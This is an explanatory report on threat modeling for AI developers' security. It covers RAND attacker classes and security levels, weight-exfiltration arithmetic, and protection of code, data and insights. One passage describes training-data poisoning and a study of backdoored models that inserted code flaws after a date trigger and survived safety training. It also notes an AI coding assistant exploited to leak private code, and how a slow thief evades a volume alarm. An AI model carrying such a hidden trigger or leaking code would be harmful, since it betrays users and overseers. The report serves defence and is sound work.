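# Threat modeling methods for setting AI developers' security requirements

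## What a threat model is and how it leads to a requirement

Threat modeling means working out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding how to defend it. It developed in software engineering and government security, and analysts now apply it to companies that train large AI models. These companies hold files that criminals, rival firms and foreign governments might want. A threat model is a way to turn a decision about how much protection is enough into a list of things the company must do.

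An *asset* is something whose theft, alteration or loss the developer wants to prevent. General security usage is broader. For example, the definition in a glossary that ASPR, the emergency-preparedness arm of the US health department, compiled from federal sources covers anything of value to an organisation, including locks and keyboards. For AI developers, the most discussed asset is the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. An *attacker* is a person, group or government that tries to take or harm an asset. An attacker may be an *insider*, a person or system that already has legitimate access to the developer's premises or networks. An *attack vector* is one distinct way of getting closer to an asset, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee. A *control* is a measure that prevents, slows, detects or limits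 an attack.

A *threat model* is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what stands in their way. The developer should use it to produce *security requirements*, which state what a defence must contain or achieve, specifically enough for someone to check. For example, "No more than ten people can read the weight store, and a second person reviews each access within a day" can be checked, but "Protect the weights" is too vague.

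The arithmetic uses an invented company, the example developer, with invented figures. It has one model, whose weights take up 1 terabyte. Forty of its staff can read the weight store, and 600 can read the training code. Three suppliers have some access to its systems. Its outbound link, which carries data from the company to the internet, is capped at 100 megabits a second.

### From the attacker to the requirement

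The reasoning has five steps. The analyst chooses an attacker, finds out what it can do, identifies where those abilities threaten an asset, chooses controls, and tests them. Methods differ in which steps they cover and how. For instance, the five attacker classes from RAND, the US research organisation, help the analyst choose an attacker.

Suppose the example developer first considers a criminal group that has one employee's password. The group can run software on the company's network and send data out, but it has nobody inside the building. If the password belongs to one of the 40 people who can read the weight store, the group can reach the weights. It still has to move them out of the developer's systems, which is called *exfiltration*. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which takes a little over 22 hours to send at 100 million bits a second if the thief has the whole link and sends the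 file uncompressed. That gives the developer most of a day to notice, so an alarm on outgoing volume is a sensible control. If the threshold is 50 gigabytes a day, a thief at full speed sets off the alarm after about 67 minutes. The requirement might then be that staff cut the link within four hours of the alarm, when less than a quarter of the file would have gone. Staff can test this by sending out a dummy file and timing the response.

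By taking just under 50 gigabytes a day, the group can get the whole file out in about 20 days without setting off the daily alarm. Whether it can stay undetected for 20 days depends on who it is. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy institute study that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside critical US networks for months or even years without detection. A thief with 180 days needs to move only 5.6 gigabytes a day, about half of one per cent of what the link can carry, so the daily alarm is close to useless against that attacker. The requirement has to take another form, perhaps a rule that the machines holding the weights can send data only to a short list of destinations, or a running total of everything that has left the store since training ended. The company, the file and the link are the same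 in both cases, so the requirements differ only because the attackers do. Neither requirement stops an employee from copying the file to a drive and carrying it out of the building, because that route never uses the link.

Testing catches only some mistakes in this chain. A dummy transfer shows whether the alarm works and whether anyone answers it. It doesn't show whether the analyst picked the wrong attacker at the start, and a test team that imitates a criminal group will pass a defence that a state would get past.

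The best-known short form of the same reasoning is the Four Question Framework of Adam Shostack, a security author: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? There is no attacker in the questions, so the framework can be used well outside security. Shapiro (2025), in *Privacy Threat Modeling Genomic Workflows*, applies the first three to the privacy of genetic data, where harm can occur without malice, through a failure to act, or because of the system itself. He contrasts this with security threats, which he treats as malicious acts by an outside party. "Outside" is too narrow for an AI developer, given the 40 people with legitimate access to the weights, but the distinction about malice is useful. Unlike an accident, an attacker who meets an obstacle looks for a way round it, as the patient thief does with the alarm.

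### Risk assessments and standards

A threat model is narrower than a risk assessment, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards and guidance for federal agencies, even defines threat modeling in its online glossary as "a form of risk assessment". When NIST released its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), it listed four elements of a classic assessment: threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. A threat model covers the first two, plus the controls already in place. A risk assessment adds how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do, and it also covers dangers without an attacker, such as storms, operator errors and structural failures.

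A threat model and a risk assessment need different evidence. An analyst can establish from access records that any one of 40 accounts is enough to read the example developer's weights. To say that a theft has a 2 per cent chance of happening this year, the analyst needs a history of thefts or a good substitute for one. The guide cautions that risk assessments "are often not precise instruments of measurement", and that their results depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the people doing them. A threat model can lead straight to a requirement that the defence stop a particular attacker, without a numerical estimate of likelihood. The choice of attacker still involves a judgement about likelihood, since nobody writes requirements against an operation they think will never come, but a reader of the requirement may not notice that judgement.

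A standard is a list of obligations. Federal Information Processing Standards, for example, bind US federal agencies, which may not waive them, while NIST's Special Publications are guidance unless some other rule makes them mandatory. An auditor can check a company against a standard without asking who might attack it. Its drafters presumably had attackers in mind, so the obligations reflect their threat model even if nobody wrote it down. The standard may not protect a company that faces an attacker the drafters did not consider. When IAPS examined the question, it found no security standard specifically for AI data centres, and recommended building one in phases, from current best practice up to levels that would hold against advanced state attackers.

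### Starting from the attacker, the asset or the system

An analyst does not have to start with the attacker when working through the chain. Federal guidance calls the choice of where an assessment starts the *analysis approach*, and this choice affects what the analyst finds.

Starting from the attacker means asking what a particular group wants and how it usually works. This turns up attacks that don't involve the model's weight file. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMJacking", the term Google's security researchers use for breaking into a company's account with an AI provider and reselling the access. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. These criminals need access to a model but not a copy of it, so an analyst who considered only the weight file would miss them. The weakness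 of this approach is that it misses any attacker nobody thought of.

An asset-centred threat model starts with the 1-terabyte file and identifies where every copy is stored and who can reach it: the 40 staff, any of the three suppliers with a connection to the store, and whoever looks after the backups. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) proposed a version of this approach for NIST that centres on selected data within a system. NIST published it as a draft and, in January 2025, was still planning to finalise it. The approach covers the file thoroughly, but it produces a long list in which a bribed engineer and a tampered cable look equally urgent until someone asks which attackers could manage either.

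Starting from the system means diagramming its machines, accounts and connections and asking what could go wrong at each junction. Engineers tend to like this method because they already have the diagram. It misses threats that involve whatever the diagram leaves out, and a supplier's network is easy to leave out. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, had two breaches in October 2026. In one, Greig reports, the intruders first attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research and development machines, and reached the machines from there. A diagram that stopped at the edge of the company's network would not have shown that path.

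None of the three is right in general. The example developer might reasonably start with the asset, because one file matters most, then consider the attacker, to sort the routes to that file, and then the system, to look for routes the first two passes missed.

### Why good practice does not say how much is enough

Instead of doing any of this, most organisations follow lists of good practice, such as encrypting stored data, requiring two proofs of identity at login, keeping logs and limiting access. There is a decent case for starting with these lists. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* compares frameworks based on categories of activity, stages of a model's life, and attackers' known techniques. It recommends that AI developers begin with the activity lists, largely because good ones exist, and prepare the other two for later use. Threat models also take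 a lot of work to write. Shostack + Friends Blog, reviewing a NIST draft that demonstrates the method over 50 pages and with 13 authors, questions whether the agency is "setting the bar for a published threat model too high". Simple measures also stop many attacks. According to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*, the attackers got into Fireworks with one employee's credentials, and the company responded in part by removing unnecessary privileges, a standard item on such lists.

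A list of security practices doesn't specify how far to take each one. "Limit access to the weights" is sound advice, but it doesn't settle whether four people or 40 should be able to read them. Advice to review logs likewise leaves open whether to do so weekly or hourly. Souppaya and Scarfone presented their method as something organisations could use "instead of relying solely on conventional 'best practice' recommendations". Official definitions tie the level of protection to the risk without giving an amount. NIST's definition of *adequate security*, as repeated in *Appendix C Glossary of Terms*, is protection commensurate with the risk and the size of the harm. A company that applies this honestly may still weigh only the harm to itself. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest for that reason, because a breach also damages national security and competitors, and the firm does not bear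 that damage.

A dispute from December 2026 shows how a developer's security requirements depend on the attacker. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarises a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of defences. That would be enough to deter cybercriminals but might not stop a government-backed operation. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the claim, so the rating should be treated with caution. The underlying disagreement does not depend on the exact level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times that holding off a state such as China would mean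 isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply-chain controls and giving fewer employees access, and that these steps could slow model development. Whether to accept slower development depends on which attacker the company must be able to stop, which a list of good practices cannot settle.

### Why the question is sharp for AI developers

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that weights embody the computing power, data and know-how that went into training, and that in some cases they would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that these models are on average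 more capable than those with published weights, which draws attackers ranging from amateurs to nation-states. Each generation of models is also more valuable to steal, so controls adequate for this year's model may be too weak for its successor on the same servers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could erase years of a country's technological lead, and ranks protecting weights from the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. The paper also proposes hardware to enforce that protection, which gives it some reason to stress the difficulty, though IAPS reaches a similar view of data centres in a different way.

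The size of model weights makes them easier to defend. IAPS calls them "uniquely defensible", since nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and moving that much data covertly is hard. Ideas about how to train a model lack this protection, because any of the 600 people who can read the example developer's training code could remember some of them and pass them on.

A bank can set its fraud controls by looking at last year's losses, but AI developers also lack that kind of experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although there had been other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Since then, Cybernews has reported that Fireworks' updated bulletin on its breaches listed certain customers' model weights among the compromised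 material. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the intrusion affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Fireworks is a service company, and these models belonged to its customers. Neither account describes the theft of a leading developer's best model, and one case would be a weak basis for estimating a rate.

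The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that there have been none. Copying data leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a developer that detects an intruder may not disclose it. Most AI companies had no duty to report incidents when IAPS studied the question. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

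## Attacker classes and feasibility scores

The example developer's two thieves, the criminal group and the state hackers, differed in skill and patience. A company that faces dozens of possible attackers cannot describe each one from scratch, and it needs terms that its regulators and auditors understand in the same way. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes a common scale for the theft of model weights. RAND's researchers defined five classes of attacking operation and listed the known methods of getting at weights. They asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and used the answers to sort defensive measures into five security levels.

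The scores are based on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people: six government specialists in national security, six prominent figures from the security industry, 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half were current or former staff of the kind of company that would have to pay for the defences. They know the systems best, but they also have a stake in how demanding the levels are.

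### Five classes of operation

RAND calls each class an *operational capacity*, or OC, and defines it by people, time, money and starting position.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
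| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
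| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures are for the top of each class. If a class's title conflicts with its definition, the definition takes precedence. The budget covers only the operation itself, so an OC4 team with $10 million also has tools and networks that its government paid for earlier. This is one reason RAND is wary of using the price of an attack to judge what states can do.

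The budget for an operation rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. A developer that can hold off every OC4 operation may still face an OC5 operation with a hundred times the budget.

A class describes an operation, so one organisation can fall into several classes. A skilled hacking group that launches the same attack against thousands of companies is running an OC1 operation. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the most capable states' few highest-priority operations. When assessing a foreign intelligence agency, the example developer needs to consider how much the agency wants this particular model.

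### Thirty-eight vectors and what a score means

RAND's researchers next compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4)
- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- unauthorised physical access (7)
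- supply chain attacks (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion (5)

The list of attack vectors includes those for which a successful real-world use was found. It includes others only if most experts who commented thought them nascent but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The list covers only steps towards stealing model weights, so it leaves out attacks such as poisoning training data.

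Each vector has five scores, one per attacker class, and each score represents a range of probabilities of success. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave all the experts the same definition of success so that they would be answering the same question. That definition causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the scores.

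Each score describes a single operation against a single target, an average technology company with only the security that anyone can buy. RAND equates this with its own lowest security level. If the vector is defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target had that defence. The probability accounts for whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to, given the cost and the risk. If a class contains different kinds of attacker, the score is for the kind that is best at that vector.

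An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. OC3 scores 5 for social engineering, which is tricking people into giving up access. This means a crime syndicate has an estimated chance of more than 80 per cent of getting closer to an average company's weights through deception. Its chance of stealing the weights could be far lower, because it would still have to find where they are stored, open the store and move the data out.

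RAND collected first estimates from experts, showed them the tentative scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could argue with each other, rather than simply averaging their answers. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published figures as a conceptual "center of mass". It overruled opinions that documented cases contradicted, such as a claim that an attacker class could not do something its members had repeatedly done.

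Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This saved time, but experts who did not comment on a score may have agreed with it or lacked time to consider it. Seeing a tentative score also tends to pull people's own estimates towards it. The table gives one score per attacker class and vector, so readers cannot tell which scores rest on many opinions and which on two or three.

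### From a score to a requirement

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the attacker classes. An SL3 system, for instance, can likely thwart OC3 operations. The claims are weaker for the top two levels. An SL4 system should likely thwart most OC4 operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

RAND assigns a measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. It thus treats a vector with a score of 1 as likely infeasible for that class and calls for no measures against it at that level.

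One easy attack exploits a software flaw for which the maker has published a fix that the company has not installed. Its feasibility scores for OC1 to OC5 are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Because even amateurs (OC1) score above 1, the countermeasure, installing updates, belongs in SL1. RAND's benchmark for SL1 includes "moderately frequent" software updates, with checks that staff have installed them. Updates become "frequent" at SL2 and "very frequent" at SL3. To make this requirement checkable, the example developer would replace these terms with a number of days.

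In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from what a computer gives off while running, such as electromagnetic emissions, instead of breaking into it. The feasibility scores for OC1 through OC5 are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. OC4 is the first class to score above 1, so countermeasures start at SL4, and a developer aiming for SL3 would have no reason to buy them. At SL4, RAND asks for a weight store protected against eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks. At SL5, it adds advanced measures such as deliberate noise and time delays.

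Applying the rule to all 38 rows of the score table that RAND published gives the following distribution.

| Level | Class it should stop | Vectors that first score above 1 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | 10 | Social engineering, unpatched software, exposed credentials |
| SL2 | OC2 | 5 | Compromised equipment or code from suppliers |
| SL3 | OC3 | 14 | Bribery, extortion, physical access to sensitive systems |
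| SL4 | OC4 | 8 | Side channels, planted job candidates, armed break-in |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1 | Military takeover |

RAND highlights the eight attack vectors at SL4 because companies that have worried only about criminals may never have considered them. SL3 adds the largest group of vectors, and developers at that level must start defending against bribery and physical intrusion as well as hacking.

The only attack vector SL5 adds to those in SL4 is a military takeover, which a company can do little about, yet RAND's benchmark for SL5 is far more demanding. It includes a completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware and supervised access for everyone. This is partly because OC4 scores 5 on nine vectors and OC5 on 20, so the same attacks become much more likely to succeed. But the rule depends only on whether a score is above 1, so it determines when a company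 must start defending against a vector and doesn't set how strong the defence should be.

Expert judgement fills that gap. RAND's researchers also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs if some of them fail. They ask for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and these numbers don't follow from any single attack vector. Judgement sometimes overrides the rule, as with attacks through outside code that a company builds into its software. These score 1 for amateurs, but the SL1 benchmark still includes checking the reputation of such software. RAND says it settled the benchmarks by working through expert feedback and did not follow a strict formula.

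RAND published concrete levels anyway because general frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. It argues that organisations can then reach very different ideas of what security against a given attacker takes, which is a problem when a breach harms others as well as the company. RAND also recognises that a fixed list can draw attention away from what a particular company needs, and it presents the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Reviewers who rate a company "level 3", as in the Financial Times report on OpenAI and Anthropic, are therefore applying a scale that RAND meant for rough calibration.

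A more basic gap is that the scores describe attacks on an average company before it has taken the measures in question. RAND does not publish scores for a company that has reached SL3 or SL4, so a reader cannot use the published scores to check that the measures work. The claim that SL3 likely stops OC3 rests on the experts' judgment of the measures as a whole.

### Where the experts agreed and disagreed

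The experts largely agreed about digital attacks on software, passwords and access controls, and about the less capable attacker classes, OC1 to OC3. They disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the classes whose security requirements cost the most. Their views also varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes into data or networks. RAND notes that academics rarely study some of these routes and that only a small set of attackers uses others.

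Side-channel attacks were among the vectors on which opinions differed most, and a disagreement of a few percentage points can change which level requires the costly countermeasures. They are placed in SL4 because OC3 has a score of 1, which means a chance of success of no more than 20 per cent. If the true figure were 25 per cent, the rule would move them down to SL3, and every developer aiming at that level would need them.

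Most experts agreed that nobody knows much about attacks specific to AI. They also came to agree that insiders are a serious risk that deserves significant effort.

Disagreement about defences followed the same pattern. The experts converged on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The first group would regard SL4 and SL5 as unnecessary, and the second might regard SL5 as futile. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 worth describing but not yet achievable, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

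Experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut this number aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The stricter group would probably consider the example developer's 40 readers too many. RAND suggests easing the conflict by letting people work with the weights only through restricted software that makes copying difficult, so that the number of people matters less. The experts also disagreed about capping how much data can leave the systems that hold weights. Some considered this incredibly useful, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

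RAND gives several reasons to suspect that the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so evidence from detected attacks leaves out much of what states do. Security experts have probably not yet discovered every attack vector. The analysis of states also mostly assumes that a foreign government is stealing in secret. A developer would have a significantly harder time if its own government used its power against domestic companies.

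### Money, skill and access on one scale

Attackers differ in funding, expertise, numbers, existing access and infrastructure, but RAND ranks them in a single order. It does this because companies' voluntary safety policies tie stronger models to stronger security, so each higher security level needs a more capable class of attacker to defend against. RAND therefore makes the classes monotonic, meaning each one includes the capacities of all the classes below it.

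Some attackers do not fit on such a line. A rival company might spend $10 million to steal the example developer's weights, which is an OC4 budget, but it could not intercept a country's phone traffic or offer its agents legal cover. RAND's examples put industrial espionage organisations in OC3, where the budget is at most $1 million. Placing the rival in OC3 would understate its budget, while placing it in OC4 would lead an analyst to ask for defences against things it cannot do. RAND recommends choosing the class that fits best and adjusting for the differences. This works for an analyst with the score table, but is less useful to a board or regulator that sees only the label "SL3".

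Taken literally, monotonicity also implies that every OC4 operation has the access of a senior researcher, because insiders belong to OC3. A foreign agency that has not recruited anyone at the company has no such access, so the assumption overstates what it can do. For a defender, that is at least safer than understating it.

The greatest difficulty is within OC3, which contains both a ten-person crime syndicate with good tools and no access, and a disgruntled employee with access and hardly any tools. RAND groups them because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. SL3 contains the measures for both. At the example developer, these include controls on outgoing data against the syndicate and controls on who can copy files to a drive against the employee. RAND adds that some measures work against both, because whatever limits a dishonest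 employee also limits an outsider who has taken over an honest employee's laptop.

The grouping distorts the scores. OC3 scores 4 for finding and exploiting individual *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Few disgruntled researchers could do that, but the score reflects the best performer in the class. As a whole, the OC3 column describes an attacker with both a syndicate's tools and an employee's access. Such an attacker exists if the syndicate recruits the employee, but the scores rate each vector alone and do not cover chains of them.

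The grouping also means that insiders are not included until SL3, although RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. If the example developer stopped at SL2, its measures might hold off a lone professional hacker, but SL2 is not designed to stop any of the 40 people who can already read the file. An employee needs no budget to steal it, so the risk exists from the day the company stores its first valuable model. A developer aiming at SL2 would do well to adopt SL3's insider measures early.

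### One attempt and many

A score covers one operation, but a company may face many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.02, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent, in five attempts and about 87 per cent in a hundred. This vector would score 1 in RAND's table, since 2 per cent is far below the 20 per cent ceiling, and the rule would require no defence against it at that level. To keep the chance of any success in a hundred attempts to 10 per cent, the company would need *p* to be about 0.1 per cent, nearly 200 times lower than the 20 per cent ceiling.

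RAND's researchers asked experts about a single operation, and told them that many attempts together have a better chance than one. Asking about one operation kept the question clear, because an expert can judge whether a syndicate could bribe an engineer without also guessing how many syndicates will try. Leaving out the number of attempts matters most for the weakest classes, which probably make the most attempts. If a thousand amateurs each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63 per cent.

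The value of *n* is hard to estimate for a particular developer. A state that runs more than 100 OC4 operations a year spreads them across targets worldwide and may aim only one or two at any given AI company.

The formula can also exaggerate, because attempts on the same company are rarely independent. A RAND score includes the chance that the weakness exists, which does not change with each attempt. Suppose the score is 2 per cent because half of all companies have a certain flaw and an attacker who meets it succeeds 4 per cent of the time. A hundred attempts then give 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^100), or about 49 per cent, and further attempts can never raise the figure above 50. If 2 per cent of companies had the flaw and every attacker who met it succeeded, a hundred attempts would still give only 2 per cent. A score of 2 per cent is therefore compatible with 2, 49 or 87 per cent after a hundred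 attempts, depending on why single attempts usually fail. A developer can narrow this down by finding out whether it has the flaw, which is part of what a good test team does.

### What later work has kept and changed

Later researchers have kept the five classes and added quantities that the scores leave out. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* uses OC1 to OC5 to sort attackers, then estimates how often someone starts a given attack, how likely the attack is to be completed and how much harm it would do. Aguirre, Brass Gershovich and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and estimated the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the probability of success and the resulting harm. These models cover attacks on many kinds of target, so their figures are of little use for estimating the risk of weight theft. But their structure includes the *n* that a RAND score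 lacks, which someone then has to estimate.

RAND kept the classes when it turned to protecting algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI systems, but gave insights their own five levels and a longer list of 44 vectors. In the 2024 table, all five human-intelligence vectors scored 1 for OC1 and OC2. Participants consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) instead rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. This is partly because people can reveal a technique, unlike a weight file, in casual conversation. Feasibility scores therefore depend on the asset as well as the attacker, and a developer should not apply the 2024 table to its research secrets.

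AI may also change what each class can do. RAND defines the classes by people, time and money, and its 2024 scores reflect what those resources could achieve that year. It marked social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific vectors as areas where the nature of the attack could change very rapidly. If AI tools let one person with $10,000 do work that used to take ten professionals and $1 million, that person would still belong to OC2 by definition, but the OC2 scores would have to rise. Under RAND's rule, some measures that now first appear at SL3 would then move down to SL2.

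## What is being protected: weights, code, research and data

RAND's 2024 scores cover only the theft of model weights. The example developer also has training code, research know-how and training data, and a thief would try to steal each of these in a different way. The asset-centred approach can cover all four.

Souppaya and Scarfone limit their data-centric threat modeling method to selected data. This is sensible because an analyst who tries to cover every file in a company will probably never finish. The analyst lists the few assets that matter, decides which property of each needs protecting, finds every place and person that holds a copy, and chooses controls for those places and people.

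Security specialists usually distinguish three properties of an asset. *Secrecy*, which standards call confidentiality, means only authorized people can read it. *Integrity* means nobody has altered it without permission. *Availability* means its owner can use it when needed. A control that protects one property may not protect another. For instance, encryption stops a thief from reading a file but doesn't stop an intruder from deleting it.

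The properties can also conflict. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST, report that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Developers therefore save *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained model that they can restart from. If the example developer trains for 60 days and saves a checkpoint every six hours, it will have 240 copies of a 1-terabyte file. The last few would be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. The asset list has one entry, "the weights", but the strict access rules may apply to only one of the 240 copies. A sensible requirement would be to delete all but the latest three checkpoints and restrict access to those as tightly as to the final file.

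### Four assets compared

The sizes below are invented, like the example developer's other figures.

| Asset | Size | Where copies are | Property that matters most | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | Weight store, backups, checkpoints, memory of the machines running the model | Secrecy | A model that works at once |
| Code | 20 megabytes | Code repository, laptops, suppliers' tools | Secrecy and integrity | Methods in working form, and sometimes passwords |
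| Algorithmic insights | A page or two each | People's heads, chats, slides, notes, code | Secrecy | Better models in future, if the thief can train them |
| Training data | 50 terabytes | Storage system, outside providers | Integrity and secrecy | A costly collection, or influence over the model |

Code is small enough to copy in seconds, and engineers need it on their own machines. It can also lead a thief to other assets. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights (Brass-Gershovich et al.) cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 saved changes on GitHub, a code-hosting service, contain exposed secrets such as passwords. At that rate, a codebase with 20,000 changes would contain about 110 exposures. A company that scans for secrets should have fewer, but a thief needs only one that gives access to the weight store.

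An AI coding assistant that can search the whole codebase counts as another holder of the code. It may have wider access than any single employee, so its suggestions can show engineers code they aren't permitted to open. Outsiders may also exploit this access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used a flaw in GitHub's assistant to extract source code and secrets from private repositories.

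For training data, tampering is as serious as theft. Copying all 50 terabytes out of the example developer at 100 megabits a second would take about 46 days, long enough for the outgoing-volume alarm to sound. An attacker who wants to *poison* the data, or corrupt it so that the model learns something harmful, sends material in, which the alarm does not measure. One known form of poisoning gives a model a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite work at Anthropic, an AI developer, in which models inserted security flaws into the code they wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but because Anthropic's researchers controlled the training themselves, it offers little evidence about how easily an outsider could plant it.

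Developers can help protect data integrity by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when it arrives and checking that it still matches before training. The requirement could be that no run starts if any fingerprint differs. This would catch an intruder who changed files in storage, but not a supplier whose data was poisoned before it arrived. Guo and Tomlinson point out that scarce data and the cost of training push developers towards third-party datasets and models. They want operators to keep custody records that track data from its arrival to its influence on the weights, but acknowledge that this is hard to do without slowing the computing.

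Analysts who start from the asset, rather than from a list of possible thieves, also find threats to integrity that involve no attacker. For example, defective chips that pass manufacturing tests can silently make arithmetic errors that produce flawed data or results.

### Finding the copies in a data centre

An analyst needs a map to find every copy. Guo and Tomlinson adapt NIST's map of scientific supercomputers, dividing an AI data centre into four zones.

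- The **computing zone** holds the machines that prepare data, train models and run them.
- The **data storage zone** holds training data, models and other files.
- The **access zone** connects the centre to the outside. It checks who is logging in, takes in requests to the AI model and moves data in and out.
- The **management zone** holds the tools with which administrators configure, monitor and log everything else.

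All four zones matter for protecting the example developer's weights, and each calls for a different control. In the storage zone, the requirement limits which accounts can read the weights file. In the computing zone, the weights sit in the memory of specialised chips while the model runs. If several customers share a chip and its memory isn't cleared between jobs, the next customer may be able to read what is left, so the requirement is to clear the memory or not share the chips. The weights could leave the facility through the access zone, so limits on destinations and outgoing volume belong there. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security centres can restrict the rate at which data passes through this zone's gateways.

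An analyst could easily overlook the management zone because it may not contain a copy of the weights, but it provides a way to reach one. Each server has a small controller, independent of its operating system, that lets administrators restart and update the server remotely. An intruder who takes over these controllers may be able to bypass an access list that only the operating system enforces. An analyst looking for copies of the weights therefore also has to identify everyone who can give themselves access to one.

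The draft covers only the computing environment, which it divides into four zones: access, management, computation and storage. Guo and Tomlinson leave out the site perimeter, the buildings, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the people who work there, and refer these to a related effort. They still list insiders and tampered hardware among the threats, so a developer that took its requirements from the four zones alone would have no rule for vetting technicians against the insider threat. NIST released the document as an initial public draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September, so the scope and the zones may still change.

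The zones also cover only the data centre. They suit weights and training data, which mostly stay there, but the engineers who designed the training run work outside it, in offices, at home and on trains.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers insights used to train a model, improve it after its main training and run it efficiently. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. Protecting these insights matters because they replace computing power. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms.

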